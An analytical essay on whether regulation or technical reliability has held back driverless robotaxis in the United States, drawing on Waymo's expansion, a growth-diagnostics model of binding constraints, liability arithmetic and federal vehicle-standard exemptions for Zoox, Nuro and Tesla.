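# Regulation, reliability and the deployment of autonomous AI: the evidence from self-driving cars

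## Self-driving cars and the dispute over what holds them back

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates, brakes and watches traffic in place of a human driver. Engineers have worked on the idea for decades. Since 2020, people in a small but growing number of cities have been able to summon one by phone and ride with nobody at the wheel. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 law review article, Smith and Wansley use "robotaxi" to mean a vehicle with no human driver that paying customers can call on demand.

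Self-driving cars were among the first AI systems to act on their own in public, where a mistake can kill a bystander. People debating how governments should treat AI therefore cite them as a precedent, usually to argue that regulators kept useful machines off the road when they were ready. Others looking at the same twenty years argue that the cars took far longer to become safe than their makers promised, in a country whose laws mostly let companies try to deploy them.

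### Who is driving

Much of what carmakers sell under names that suggest autonomy is driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human must watch and remains the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, even if its owner rarely touches the wheel. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human expected to take over immediately. The two differ in who has to notice trouble. If a driver-assistance system misses a stopped truck, the human has to catch the error. In a robotaxi nobody has that job, so the system must handle rare events as well as ordinary ones, or at least stop somewhere safe. A video of an hour's faultless driving therefore proves very little, because the hard cases may come up only once in many thousands of miles.

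SAE International, an engineers' standards body, sorts these arrangements into six levels. At Level 0 the human drives, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. Level 1 adds continuous help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both, under constant human supervision. A Level 3 system drives by itself in limited conditions but can prompt the human to take over. A Level 4 system also drives in limited conditions, but within them it never needs the human, and it brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. Robotaxis are Level 4. Level 5 would do the same wherever a competent person could drive, but nobody offers it. The levels describe only how the human and the system divide the driving, so a Level 4 car can still drive badly.

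Much confusion about regulation comes from mixing up driver assistance with driverless operation, which means driving on public roads with no human in the vehicle able or required to take over. Driver assistance has spread through the American car fleet without makers needing advance approval. The complaint that the law holds self-driving cars back is about driverless operation.

Even a Level 4 system works only within its "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and hours that its developer designed it for. Narrowing these conditions makes the problem easier, and developers have generally started with slower streets in places with good weather. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, drove on freeways itself for years before it offered California passengers freeway trips in November 2025 (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). It later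 had freeways open in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), but withdrew them everywhere after a California order in November 2026. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, notes that the service still runs mainly in lower-speed areas. In Denver, for example, Waymo operates only on certain roads, and their number can fall.

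Developers begin with a safety driver, an employee in the vehicle who watches and intervenes during testing or early service. Removing that person is the most important step, and Waymo does it gradually. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company starts with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. The car news site InsideEVs followed the later stages in 2025, when Waymo removed the safety operators in Miami, gave rides to its own employees, and planned paid public rides for the following year. Public launches are also gradual. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that service began opening gradually in San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), it wasn't until 14 October that anyone there could download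 the app and ride.

Cars with no one in the driver's seat still rely on remote assistance, in which staff outside the vehicle respond to its queries or guide it when it is stuck. For example, a car might stop at a blocked lane and send its camera view to an operator, who picks a way around for the car to drive. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that companies would earn more trust by being open about such limits. How often a fleet needs this help also indicates how reliable the system is and affects the cost of each ride.

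### From desert races to paid rides

In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across some 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a course of similar length, and a Stanford car won. The third contest, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with one another.

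Google hired several of the contestants and began its own project in 2009. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. The next year Waymo started running cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver aboard. That December Waymo began charging for rides around Phoenix, at first with safety drivers. It opened fully driverless rides to the public there in 2020, according to BGR's *Waymo Is Expanding Its Robotaxi Fleet To These Major US Cities*.

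The Chinese technology company Baidu began charging for driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to do so throughout San Francisco. Two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and by the end of 2024 General Motors had stopped funding the service. Waymo kept operating and had given about 20 million rides by February 2026, 15 million of them in 2025, according to company figures that Hong (2026) quotes in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

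### The service in December 2026

Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week, Nusca reported on 19 November 2026. According to state records cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. The two figures cover different months and the company's is rounded, but California seems to account for about seven in ten of Waymo's rides. This complicates the simple claim that regulation holds self-driving cars back, because California has special rules for robotaxis and, as Smith and Wansley point out, requires much more of their developers than of ordinary drivers.

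Waymo's own map, the closest thing to a company count, showed 15 American cities in service and another 15 "up next" when Hong reported on it on 30 October 2026. The launches also add up to 15. Waymo started the year in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, then added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando and Nashville. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed on 1 September. Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026).

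On 17 November Paoletto also gave 15 cities, while Aguilar Prieto, citing the company, gave 13 "operating areas". The September counts had already differed. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas after that month's first launches, and Compton counted 14 cities. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each source defines an open city. San Antonio's service stopped for a time and then resumed. Denver and Las Vegas both started by invitation, and if they were still closed to the general public in November, leaving them out would give exactly 13. That is a guess, though, and 15 is the safer number.

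The number of cities also makes the expansion look faster than it is. In February Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. By November it had more than doubled its number of cities, while its weekly rides had grown by about a quarter, though the figures are rounded. Waymo said it aimed to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Electrek.

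Other American operators are smaller or newer. Zoox, which Amazon owns, was selling rides in Las Vegas before Waymo arrived. Nevada's transport authority has approved up to 8,000 driverless vehicles for the county around the city over twelve months: as many as 5,000 for Tesla, 1,000 for Waymo, and 1,000 for Uber working with Zoox and another developer, Motional. These figures are upper limits and don't show how many cars are in service. 商傳媒, which reported them, put the national fleet of Waymo, the market leader, at a little over 4,000, just over half the number approved for this one county.

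The largest service in China is Baidu's Apollo Go. It operates in Wuhan and other cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In October 2025 Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, comparable to Waymo's volume at the time. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, run driverless services in Beijing, Guangzhou and other places. Waymo is preparing to open in London and Tokyo.

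### Two explanations

On one account, the law is holding back cars that are ready for wider use. A system that carries passengers through San Francisco could probably manage a good part of Boston, although Boston's snow makes that less certain. But Massachusetts, New York and New Jersey require a human operator behind the wheel, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*, and no improvement in the car would make a driverless service lawful under such a rule. Lack of interest is not the reason, since Waymo includes both Boston and New York on its published map of current and coming cities. Federal vehicle standards developed around cars with human drivers, states and sometimes cities require their own permits, and an official order can close part of a service overnight. A developer may sensibly build for the places that allow driverless cars and leave the rest for later, in which case the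 law affects development well beyond the places that forbid them. Waymo's safety figures show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, and if they hold up elsewhere, the delay also means more injuries. Waymo's description of itself fits this account: "We are no longer proving a concept; we are scaling a commercial reality." However, it wrote that while announcing a $16 billion funding round.

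The rival account is that the law mostly allowed driverless cars, but the cars were not ready. American makers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards, while European makers need approval before they sell; Smith and Wansley think people often overstate this contrast but accept that it is real. Arizona applied its existing ride-hailing rules to robotaxis. Texas passed a permissive law in 2017, and Waymo's first public service there began in 2025. If regulation had been the main obstacle, driverless cars should have become common in the permissive states years ago. Liu and colleagues, engineers who work on testing such vehicles, call safety "a critical barrier to widespread adoption", but they assert this as the premise of their own testing scheme, so it is only expert opinion. They also cite a finding that over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happen with no unusual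 road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand, which suggests that everyday driving is still part of the problem. The slow spread through permissive states could also have other causes, such as the cost of cars and depots, which can make even a legal and capable robotaxi too expensive to run.

What holds self-driving cars back may differ by time and place. No change in the law would have produced a robotaxi in 2005, when finishing a desert course was an achievement. In Boston today, the law clearly bars driverless service, so no such service can yet test whether the cars could cope with the winter there.

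It is less clear whether regulation or the technology held back Waymo's 2026 launch in San Diego. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported on 8 July that Waymo would take the human supervisors out of its cars there. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego* (Aere, 2026) reported on 21 August that the company had final approval for service, and the first public rides followed on 1 September. This timing suggests that Waymo was waiting for the permit, but it opened Denver and Tampa on the same day, under the laws of two other states, which suggests that it was following its own schedule. The launch date alone cannot settle whether the permit or the car was ready last.

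## What it means to call something the constraint

A binding constraint is a limit whose removal, with all else unchanged, would bring more or earlier deployment. A rule can be strict, expensive and unpopular without meeting this definition. The San Diego permit, however much paperwork it involved, delayed Waymo's launch only if Waymo would have opened before 1 September without it.

### The removal test in economics

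Economists who study poor countries use a version of this test. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, objected to the habit of handing governments a long list of reforms. Governments can carry out only a few at a time, so they should start with those that bring the largest gain. The paper expresses the effect of a distortion, such as a tax, on people's welfare as

$$\frac{du}{d\tau_j} = -\lambda_j + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial(\mu^s_i - \mu^p_i)}{\partial \tau_j}$$

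Here $u$ is the welfare of the average person, $\tau_j$ is the size of distortion $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the direct gain from reducing it slightly. The sum is the total of the side effects on other distorted activities, where the value to society ($\mu^s$) differs from the value to private businesses and households ($\mu^p$). Economists can rarely work out those side effects in advance, so Hausmann and colleagues recommend ranking reforms by their direct gain, $\lambda_j$.

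A large $\tau$ does not imply a large $\lambda$. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax will change little if businesses see nothing worth investing in. Similarly, a state could repeal an elaborate permit scheme and still get no robotaxis if the cars cannot handle its roads. Removing a policy can even do harm through its side effects. For example, cutting a tariff on parts can make things worse if a tariff on the finished product has already made the industry that produces it too large.

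Brazil and El Salvador both invested little in the 1990s, but for different reasons. Brazil was short of savings. It had borrowed heavily abroad, and in 1998 its overnight interest rate was over 30 percent after inflation. El Salvador's banks had more money than local borrowers wanted, and lent the surplus to businesses in neighboring countries. Extra savings would have helped Brazil but done little for El Salvador. Two cities may also lack robotaxis for different reasons, so a reform that lets robotaxis into one city might do nothing for the other.

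Removing one constraint can also expose the next. After modest reforms, the Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues take the crisis as a sign that weak institutions had become the limit. For this reason, Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, insist that identifying the most binding constraint requires studying more than one factor. A history of robotaxis therefore has to cover both the law and the engineering to show which one was the obstacle.

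### A model with three dates

For a single city, three dates are enough for a simple model. The permission date ($P$) is when the law first allows driverless service. The readiness date ($R$) is when a developer would start that service if the law allowed it, judging only by how well the system works. The third date ($A$) is when the service becomes affordable to run. Service starts when all three conditions hold, which means at the latest of the three dates:

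$$\text{start} = \max(P, R, A)$$

The delay due to law is the start date minus the later of the other two:

$$\text{legal delay} = \text{start} - \max(R, A)$$

Swapping $P$ and $R$ in the second formula gives the delay due to reliability. The table shows both delays for three invented cities where the service was affordable from the beginning.

| City | Permission date | Readiness date | Service starts | Delay due to law | Delay due to reliability |
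|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2015 | 2020 | 2020 | None | 5 years |
| B | Still closed in 2026 | 2025 | Not yet | At least 1 year, and growing | None |
| C | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | None | None |

City A could have kept its ban until 2020 without delaying anything. In City B, each further month of the ban delays service by a month. But if service there will not be affordable until 2028, the ban causes no delay as long as the city lifts it by then, even though the ban outlasted the engineering problem.

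In City C, service would have started earlier only if the law had been repealed sooner and the cars had also been ready sooner. Either change alone would have made no difference, because the other obstacle would have remained. A legal delay of zero therefore shows only that repealing the law early would not have helped by itself, not that the law was harmless. San Diego may be like City C, since its permit and launch came so close together.

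The model also measures only when service starts, but a cap on the number of cars or a ban on freeway driving can constrain that service for years after the first paid ride.

### Where the dates depend on each other

The formulas treat the three dates as independent, but often they aren't. Regulators may wait for evidence of reliability before they give permission. Suppose a developer is ready in 2022 and the regulator then spends a year checking its record. Service starts in 2023, and the formulas give a legal delay of one year and no delay due to reliability. But if the developer had been ready in 2020, the check would have ended in 2021 and service would have started two years sooner. So reliability also delayed the service, even though permission came last.

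Under EU rules, the design that the regulator approves includes the weather in which a system may drive, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. A developer whose car cannot handle snow would have no basis for seeking approval to drive in it, so permission to drive in snow can hardly come before the car is ready to do so.

When readiness depends on the law instead, the formula understates legal delay. Road testing improves a system, so a city that forbids testing can postpone the date when the system is ready to operate there. Say a system works well elsewhere by 2021 but needs two years of practice on a particular city's streets. The city bans all testing until 2024, then allows testing and driverless service together. The developer is ready in 2026 and starts service at once, so the formula gives a legal delay of zero. Without the ban,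 service could have started in 2023, so the law delayed it by three years, all of which the formula counts as technical delay.

How much a city's ban on testing matters depends on how much the developer can learn elsewhere. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes preparing for winter by driving in snowy cities such as Detroit and Denver, provoking skids on closed courses, and running simulations. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported that Waymo's cars arrived just before the city's hottest, driest winter in nearly a century and encountered hardly any snow. But Waymo told Denver7 that "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet", and gave snowstorms in Minneapolis as an example. If so, a ban on testing in one city does little damage, though it would do a lot if every snowy city adopted one.

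However, Waymo was defending its Denver launch plans at the time, and some knowledge is local. PhillyVoice reported that the company was also studying "how each city responds to snow", including road maintenance, closures and changes to public transit. A company can gather some of this knowledge even under restrictive laws, as long as someone sits behind the wheel of its cars. Waymo has filmed its cars in the snow in New York, for example.

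Expectations are harder to put a date on. Hausmann and colleagues count "actual or expected" taxes when they work out the return on an investment, because investors respond to both. A developer who expects a ban, or ruinous lawsuits, may spend less on the system or never begin. The system is then ready later, even though no law applies yet, and again the delay looks technical. This could happen, but anyone who wants to blame the law can also cite fear of future rules whenever no legal delay is visible. The claim needs specific support, such as investment that fell or moved to another state after a government proposed a rule.

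### Good enough for snow, but not for court

Some people in online debates about AI policy argue that self-driving cars already work fairly well in snow, but that makers keep them out of it because they would still crash often enough to invite lawsuits. They conclude that the technology is essentially finished and that the main obstacle is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes.

The removal test does not settle whether liability or reliability is the binding constraint. If a legislature abolished liability for crashes in snow, a maker might start winter service, which suggests that the constraint is liability. But the maker might also start if engineers made the car as safe in snow as on a dry road, which suggests that it is reliability. The maker's liability cost per mile is the number of crashes per mile multiplied by the payment per crash, so reducing either one far enough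 can make the service worthwhile.

It helps to compare what the maker pays for a crash with the harm the crash does. A winter service might earn 60 cents a mile before crash costs and injure someone once every million miles, doing $500,000 of harm each time.

- If courts make the company pay exactly for the harm, crashes cost it 50 cents a mile, and the service runs at a small profit.
- If courts make it pay $1 million for the same injury, crashes cost a dollar a mile and the cars stay parked. Here the law is a separate barrier, because the service would have covered all the harm it did.
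- If the cars crash twice as often and courts charge only for the harm, crashes again cost a dollar a mile. Abolishing liability would put the cars on the road, but only by leaving injured people to bear the cost.

In the last case, makers pay for the harm their cars' unreliability causes, so the obstacle is the unreliability rather than the liability. The online argument depends on the middle case. Its proponents have to show that makers would pay more than the cost of the harm they do, perhaps because juries punish a company more heavily than an ordinary driver, or because defending even a groundless lawsuit is expensive.

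Waymo's public statements don't show this. In September 2025 the Denver Gazette (2025) reported that David Margines, the company's director of product management, had told Boston officials that Waymo had "not yet validated the Waymo Driver for fully driverless operations" in snow. Developers validate a system by testing it until they are satisfied that it meets their own standard. That November Waymo (2025) reported progress in heavier snow but was still validating its newest system for snow and ice. The company then opened in Denver, which gets about 56 inches of snow a year, without saying whether the cars would drive in it, according to The Next Web.

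These statements are only moderate evidence, because a company is unlikely to tell city officials that it fears lawsuits, and that fear may be one reason its internal standard is high. Still, the stated reason is that the system has not passed the maker's tests, and there is no comparable support for the claim that the system works well enough and only liability holds it back. Better evidence for that claim would be a system that had passed its maker's snow tests but stayed parked because no insurer would cover it at a price that reflected its crash record. It would also help to find a maker that launched winter service in places that limit damages before equally snowy places that don't.

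### Immature by whose standard

In the snow case, whether a car is mature "enough" depends on the standard it must meet, and several parties set standards. A developer decides what its system must pass before the safety driver leaves. A regulator may demand its own evidence before giving permission. Courts and insurers put a price on failures afterwards, and passengers can refuse to get in.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) finds the case for two of these standards compelling. One asks whether the cars crash less than human drivers. The other treats them like a new cancer drug, which has to follow the rules for trials even though patients would die of cancer anyway. A car that crashes somewhat less often than people do could be ready by the first standard and remain unproven by the second for years. Someone who calls the car immature during those years may mean only that it hasn't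 yet met the regulator's standard, in which case "the technology was not ready" and "the law did not allow it" describe the same delay.

The date model avoids this confusion by using the developer's own standard for readiness. The drawback is that a reckless developer gets an earlier readiness date than a careful one with the same car. An early launch therefore shows that a company was willing to start, but doesn't establish that its system was safe.

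Readiness also covers more than driving skill. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo would benefit if that were true, since it would protect its head start over newer rivals. But its winter preparations include practical work besides improving the driving software, such as adjusting how its electric cars charge in freezing weather.

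### What would count as evidence

Mercer-Blackman writes in *Constraints to growth* that, in practice, almost any issue can look like a major constraint in some context. The best protection is to decide beforehand what each explanation predicts. Rodrik (2013) concedes in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* that nobody can be sure of having found the right constraint, but he offers some useful checks, including that "a constant cannot explain a change". If a state's permissive law stays the same for eight years and service arrives in the eighth, something other than that law must have changed.

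If law is the constraint, a developer that already runs cars without human drivers in similar streets and weather elsewhere should start service soon after getting permission. That timing alone is weak evidence, since the regulator may have withheld permission until the car was ready. A comparison between neighboring places with similar roads, weather and demand but different laws is much stronger evidence. Prices can also help identify a constraint because, as Hausmann notes, whatever is holding an economy back is usually scarce and therefore expensive. Nobody sells permission to run robotaxis, but a developer that pays for depots and a test fleet in a city that does not yet allow the service probably expects to be ready when the law changes. The rapid spread of lightly regulated driver assistance is weaker evidence than it seems that law is holding robotaxis back, because driver assistance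 also needs far less reliability.

If reliability is the constraint, there should be long delays between permission and service, the same gaps in service should appear under very different laws, and developers should withdraw from places where they may lawfully operate. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 23 November 2026 because of expected rain and unusually high tides, after a week in which its cars had stalled in heavy rain, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026). The pause is evidence that reliability is the constraint, but weaker evidence than a purely private decision would be. The company announced it together with the mayor, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), and the mayor may have pressed for it.

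If cost is the constraint, we would expect a developer with permission and a working driverless service to serve only the districts with the most customers, or not to expand at all. The clearest sign would be launches that followed a fall in vehicle prices, in places where neither the law nor the software had changed.

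## What American federal law and liability demand of a driverless car

Several governments can keep a driverless car off American roads, in different ways, so permission does not come as a single event. The legal barriers come in five kinds.

| Kind of barrier | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Driverless service is unlawful, however well the car drives | Massachusetts requires a human operator behind the wheel |
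| Permit before operation | An agency must approve the service before it starts | California issues permits for robotaxis |
| Design standard | A maker may not sell or deploy a vehicle that lacks certain features | Federal rules require a foot-operated brake |
| Order after the fact | An agency stops or restricts a service that is already running | California closed its freeways to Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026 |
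| Liability | A company must pay for the harm its cars do | A jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla |

States impose most of the prohibitions and permit requirements, while the federal government sets nearly all vehicle design standards. Both levels of government issue orders, and liability comes mainly from state law. Better engineering can help a developer win a permit or get an order lifted, and it reduces what the company pays for crashes. It does not remove a prohibition, and it may not help with a design standard, which can require a brake pedal however well the car drives.

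### The vehicle and its driver

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the first federal vehicle standards took effect in January 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces these standards. States license drivers, register and inspect vehicles, set insurance rules and write traffic law, according to *Driving the Future of AV Regulations*, which CSIS, a Washington policy institute, published in 2021 with funding from Cruise. This division worked while the driver and the vehicle were separate, but in a robotaxi the driver is part of the vehicle, so both levels of government have some claim to regulate it.

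American makers certify their own cars, and NHTSA later tests vehicles, investigates doubtful ones and requires recalls. This works only if a maker can tell in advance whether its car passes, so the Act requires the standards to be objective. CSIS also defends self-certification, arguing that government approval before sale is poorly suited to cars whose software changes regularly.

Driving itself is hard to regulate because the tests must be objective. Engineers can measure a stopping distance, but NHTSA has not yet settled on a test of whether a computer handles traffic well. When it ruled on Zoox's vehicle in July 2026, it noted that "there are no performance requirements" for a driving system that replaces a human, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Federal law therefore has no standard for how a robotaxi drives, although it has one for its mirrors.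 NHTSA can still demand a recall if the driving proves dangerous.

Before states began passing special statutes, it was not obvious that a computer could lawfully drive at all. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor and one of the two authors of *Regulating Robotaxis*, took up the question in a study that he released in 2012 and published in 2014 as *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*. His starting point was that people may do what the law does not forbid, so he looked for a prohibition in three places:

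- The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949, which binds the United States, requires every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it. Smith thought that a human who could intervene would probably satisfy this.
- Federal vehicle standards contained no general bar to automated driving.
- State vehicle codes took a licensed human driver for granted, and some of their rules could cause trouble, such as New York's requirement to keep a hand on the wheel. But most of them probably did not forbid a computer to steer.

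Smith's argument is stronger for a car with a person in it than for an empty one, because the treaty point depends on someone being able to step in. Still, events have mostly supported him. Google tested its cars on California roads for years before the state had a statute on them, and Arizona fitted robotaxis into its existing ride-hailing rules. If he was right, many states permitted driverless cars before any were ready. Smith (2026), *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, a letter to three senators, treats the company as the driver, acting through its software and its remote staff.

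### Cars without pedals

Federal standards can be a serious obstacle for a vehicle with no place for a human driver. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the brake standard: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Other standards cover mirrors, the wipers and defrosters that keep a driver's view clear, and turn signals that cancel as the steering wheel turns back.

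Accounts differ on whether federal law requires a steering wheel. *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026) lists it among the controls that federal law has long mandated, and CSIS did the same. But according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, says that the standards do not require a steering wheel and only refer to one indirectly. His agency enforces the rules, so his reading is safer to rely on.

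This matters little to a company that converts an ordinary car. Waymo has generally bought vehicles with a wheel and pedals, added sensors and computers, and left the controls in working order, so its cars still have a foot brake. Such a car needs no special permission from NHTSA, and the states decide whether it may operate without a driver.

Google built a small pod that could operate without a steering wheel or pedals, and asked NHTSA how the federal safety standards would apply to it. The agency replied in February 2016 that it could treat the computer as the driver, which removed several difficulties. But the brake rule required a "foot control", and NHTSA could not interpret those words to allow a car without pedals, so it would have to change the rule or grant an exemption. Waymo replaced the pods with Chrysler minivans in 2017. NHTSA did not propose dropping the pedal requirement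 for driverless vehicles until June 2026.

### Exemptions, case by case

A maker whose vehicle does not meet a standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) sets out the procedure. The maker must show that the exemption serves the public interest and that it qualifies on one of four legal grounds. Zoox claimed that full compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. NHTSA asks its own questions, publishes the application for comment, and then decides, with whatever conditions it thinks appropriate. An exemption like Zoox's covers at most 2,500 vehicles per maker in any twelve-month period.

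A separate exemption lets companies run noncompliant vehicles for research or demonstrations. NHTSA reserved it for imports until 2025, when it made American-built vehicles eligible too. The restriction had left domestic makers worse off than foreign ones. Between 2016 and 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported automated vehicles this way, according to its letter approving Zoox's demonstration rides (NHTSA, 2025).

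| Maker and vehicle | Date of request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, a Chevrolet Bolt without controls | January 2018 | GM withdrew the request in late 2020, with no decision |
| Nuro, a small delivery vehicle | October 2018 | NHTSA approved it in February 2020 |
| General Motors, the Cruise Origin | February 2022 | GM withdrew the request in October 2024, with no decision |
| Zoox, free demonstration rides | 5 June 2025 | NHTSA approved them on 4 August 2025 |
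| Zoox, commercial service | 22 August 2025 | NHTSA approved it on 30 July 2026, for two years |
| Tesla, the Cybercab | None | Tesla certified the car itself and launched it on 3 September 2026; NHTSA is investigating |

Nuro had the easiest case for an exemption because its vehicle was slow and carried groceries instead of people, so fewer standards applied to it. Nuro argued that leaving out the side mirrors made the vehicle narrower, and that having no windshield meant less glass to shatter. NHTSA took about 16 months to grant the exemption, in February 2020. Nuro's fleet never came anywhere near the exemption's limit, and in 2024 the company turned to licensing its software to other companies. Federal law may have delayed Nuro's first vehicles of this design, but the exemption did not keep the fleet small after it was granted.

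General Motors waited nearly three years for an answer about the Bolt, but an approval in 2018 would probably have changed little because Cruise was not ready. In July 2019 Cruise put off its planned San Francisco service because the cars needed more testing, and it did not carry the public there without a human driver until 2022.

The Origin is harder to judge. The slow federal process was a real reason for GM to give up on it, but probably not enough by itself. The Origin was a purpose-built shuttle with facing seats and no controls, and the request for it had been pending at NHTSA for more than two years when GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024. GM blamed regulatory uncertainty about the design, but also said that the next Bolt would cost much less per car. By then Cruise had been recovering for nine months from the San Francisco crash that ended its driverless service.

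Zoox is the best evidence that federal law can be the binding constraint. In 2022 the company declared that its vehicle met every standard, and NHTSA opened an inquiry. Just Auto reported that the 2025 demonstration exemption ended the dispute on condition that Zoox remove or cover up its claims of compliance. Zoox could then give rides to the public but could not charge for them. After receiving the commercial exemption, it still needed clearance from Nevada and California, according to Smart Cities Dive, but by mid-September it was selling rides in Las Vegas. Zoox was very likely waiting for federal permission, since it had carried passengers free for months and began charging within seven weeks of getting it.

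The delay was fairly modest, though. The commercial application took a little over eleven months, some of which was spent on exchanges with Zoox. The official record of the grant lists answers from the company in January and more documents in March (NHTSA, 2026). The cap did not limit Zoox either, since Axios put its whole fleet at 105 vehicles, about 4 percent of one year's allowance.

NHTSA also controls how Zoox operates its cars. The demonstration exemption named the roads they could use, initially allowed no more than 50 to operate at once, and ruled out snow, heavy rain and winds above 25 miles an hour. Under the commercial exemption, Zoox needs "Operational Authorizations", which NHTSA can widen as the system matures, according to NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*. A maker can start with an initial authorization and ask for more later, according to the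 law firm Baker Donelson. In effect, a robotaxi without pedals needs a federal operating permit, but a converted car doing the same driving does not. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) raises the concern that oversight designed around Zoox's progress will favor Zoox over its rivals.

Tesla skipped the process for its two-seat Cybercab, which has no permanently attached wheel, pedals or mirrors. It certified that the car meets all applicable standards and began commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to such a car. It sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, including how a car without a foot control meets the brake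 standard and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify it. Rivers reports that Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October, but that the public version is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential.

In early November the audit had produced no published finding. If Tesla's reading of the standards is right, Zoox may never have needed its exemption. If it is wrong, NHTSA could order Tesla's cars off the road or require changes to them. The design standards did not prevent the launch, but they left Tesla at risk of such an order later.

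Federal design standards have held back only vehicles without controls for a human driver, and the clearest loss is about a year of paid rides from Zoox's small fleet. The standards have not held back the converted cars with which Waymo built its service, although they may have discouraged Waymo and others from designing something better. A maker considering a factory for pedal-free cars had reason to hesitate when it could sell only 2,500 a year and might wait years for permission. Such lost investment is hard to measure, but GM's complaint about the Origin suggests that it is real.

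### Attempts to change the federal rules

Congress has tried several times to raise the cap. The SELF DRIVE Act passed the House of Representatives without a recorded vote in 2017. It would have let each maker obtain exemptions for 25,000 vehicles in the first year, rising in stages to 100,000, and barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. A Senate committee approved a companion bill, AV START, that October. CSIS reports that it never reached a floor vote because a group of senators objected to, among other things, the number of exemptions and weak reporting requirements. A revised draft failed in December 2018. In 2021 Senator John Thune proposed a smaller increase, to 15,000 vehicles in the first year and 80,000 in the third, but his proposal was dropped before the committee voted on the larger bill.

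A higher cap would have put few extra cars on the road at the time. By 2021 only GM and Nuro had applied for exemptions for automated vehicles, and neither needed more cars than the existing limit allowed. The claim that the bills' failure led to avoidable deaths therefore depends on showing that a higher cap would have encouraged makers to invest, or that overriding state laws would have let cars that were ready operate in new cities.

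The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 was before the House when Smith wrote to the senators in February. It would require makers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. It would also limit what states can do, and Smith thinks it could stop NHTSA from requiring even basic controls that would let a firefighter move a stalled robotaxi. Such measures could also become law through the five-year highway bill that leaders of the House transport committee introduced in May, since members often try to attach provisions to bills likely to pass. NACo (2026), the association of American counties, put the highway bill's cost at $580 billion and still described it as a proposal in mid-July. States still had power over robotaxis in November, when California issued its freeway order.

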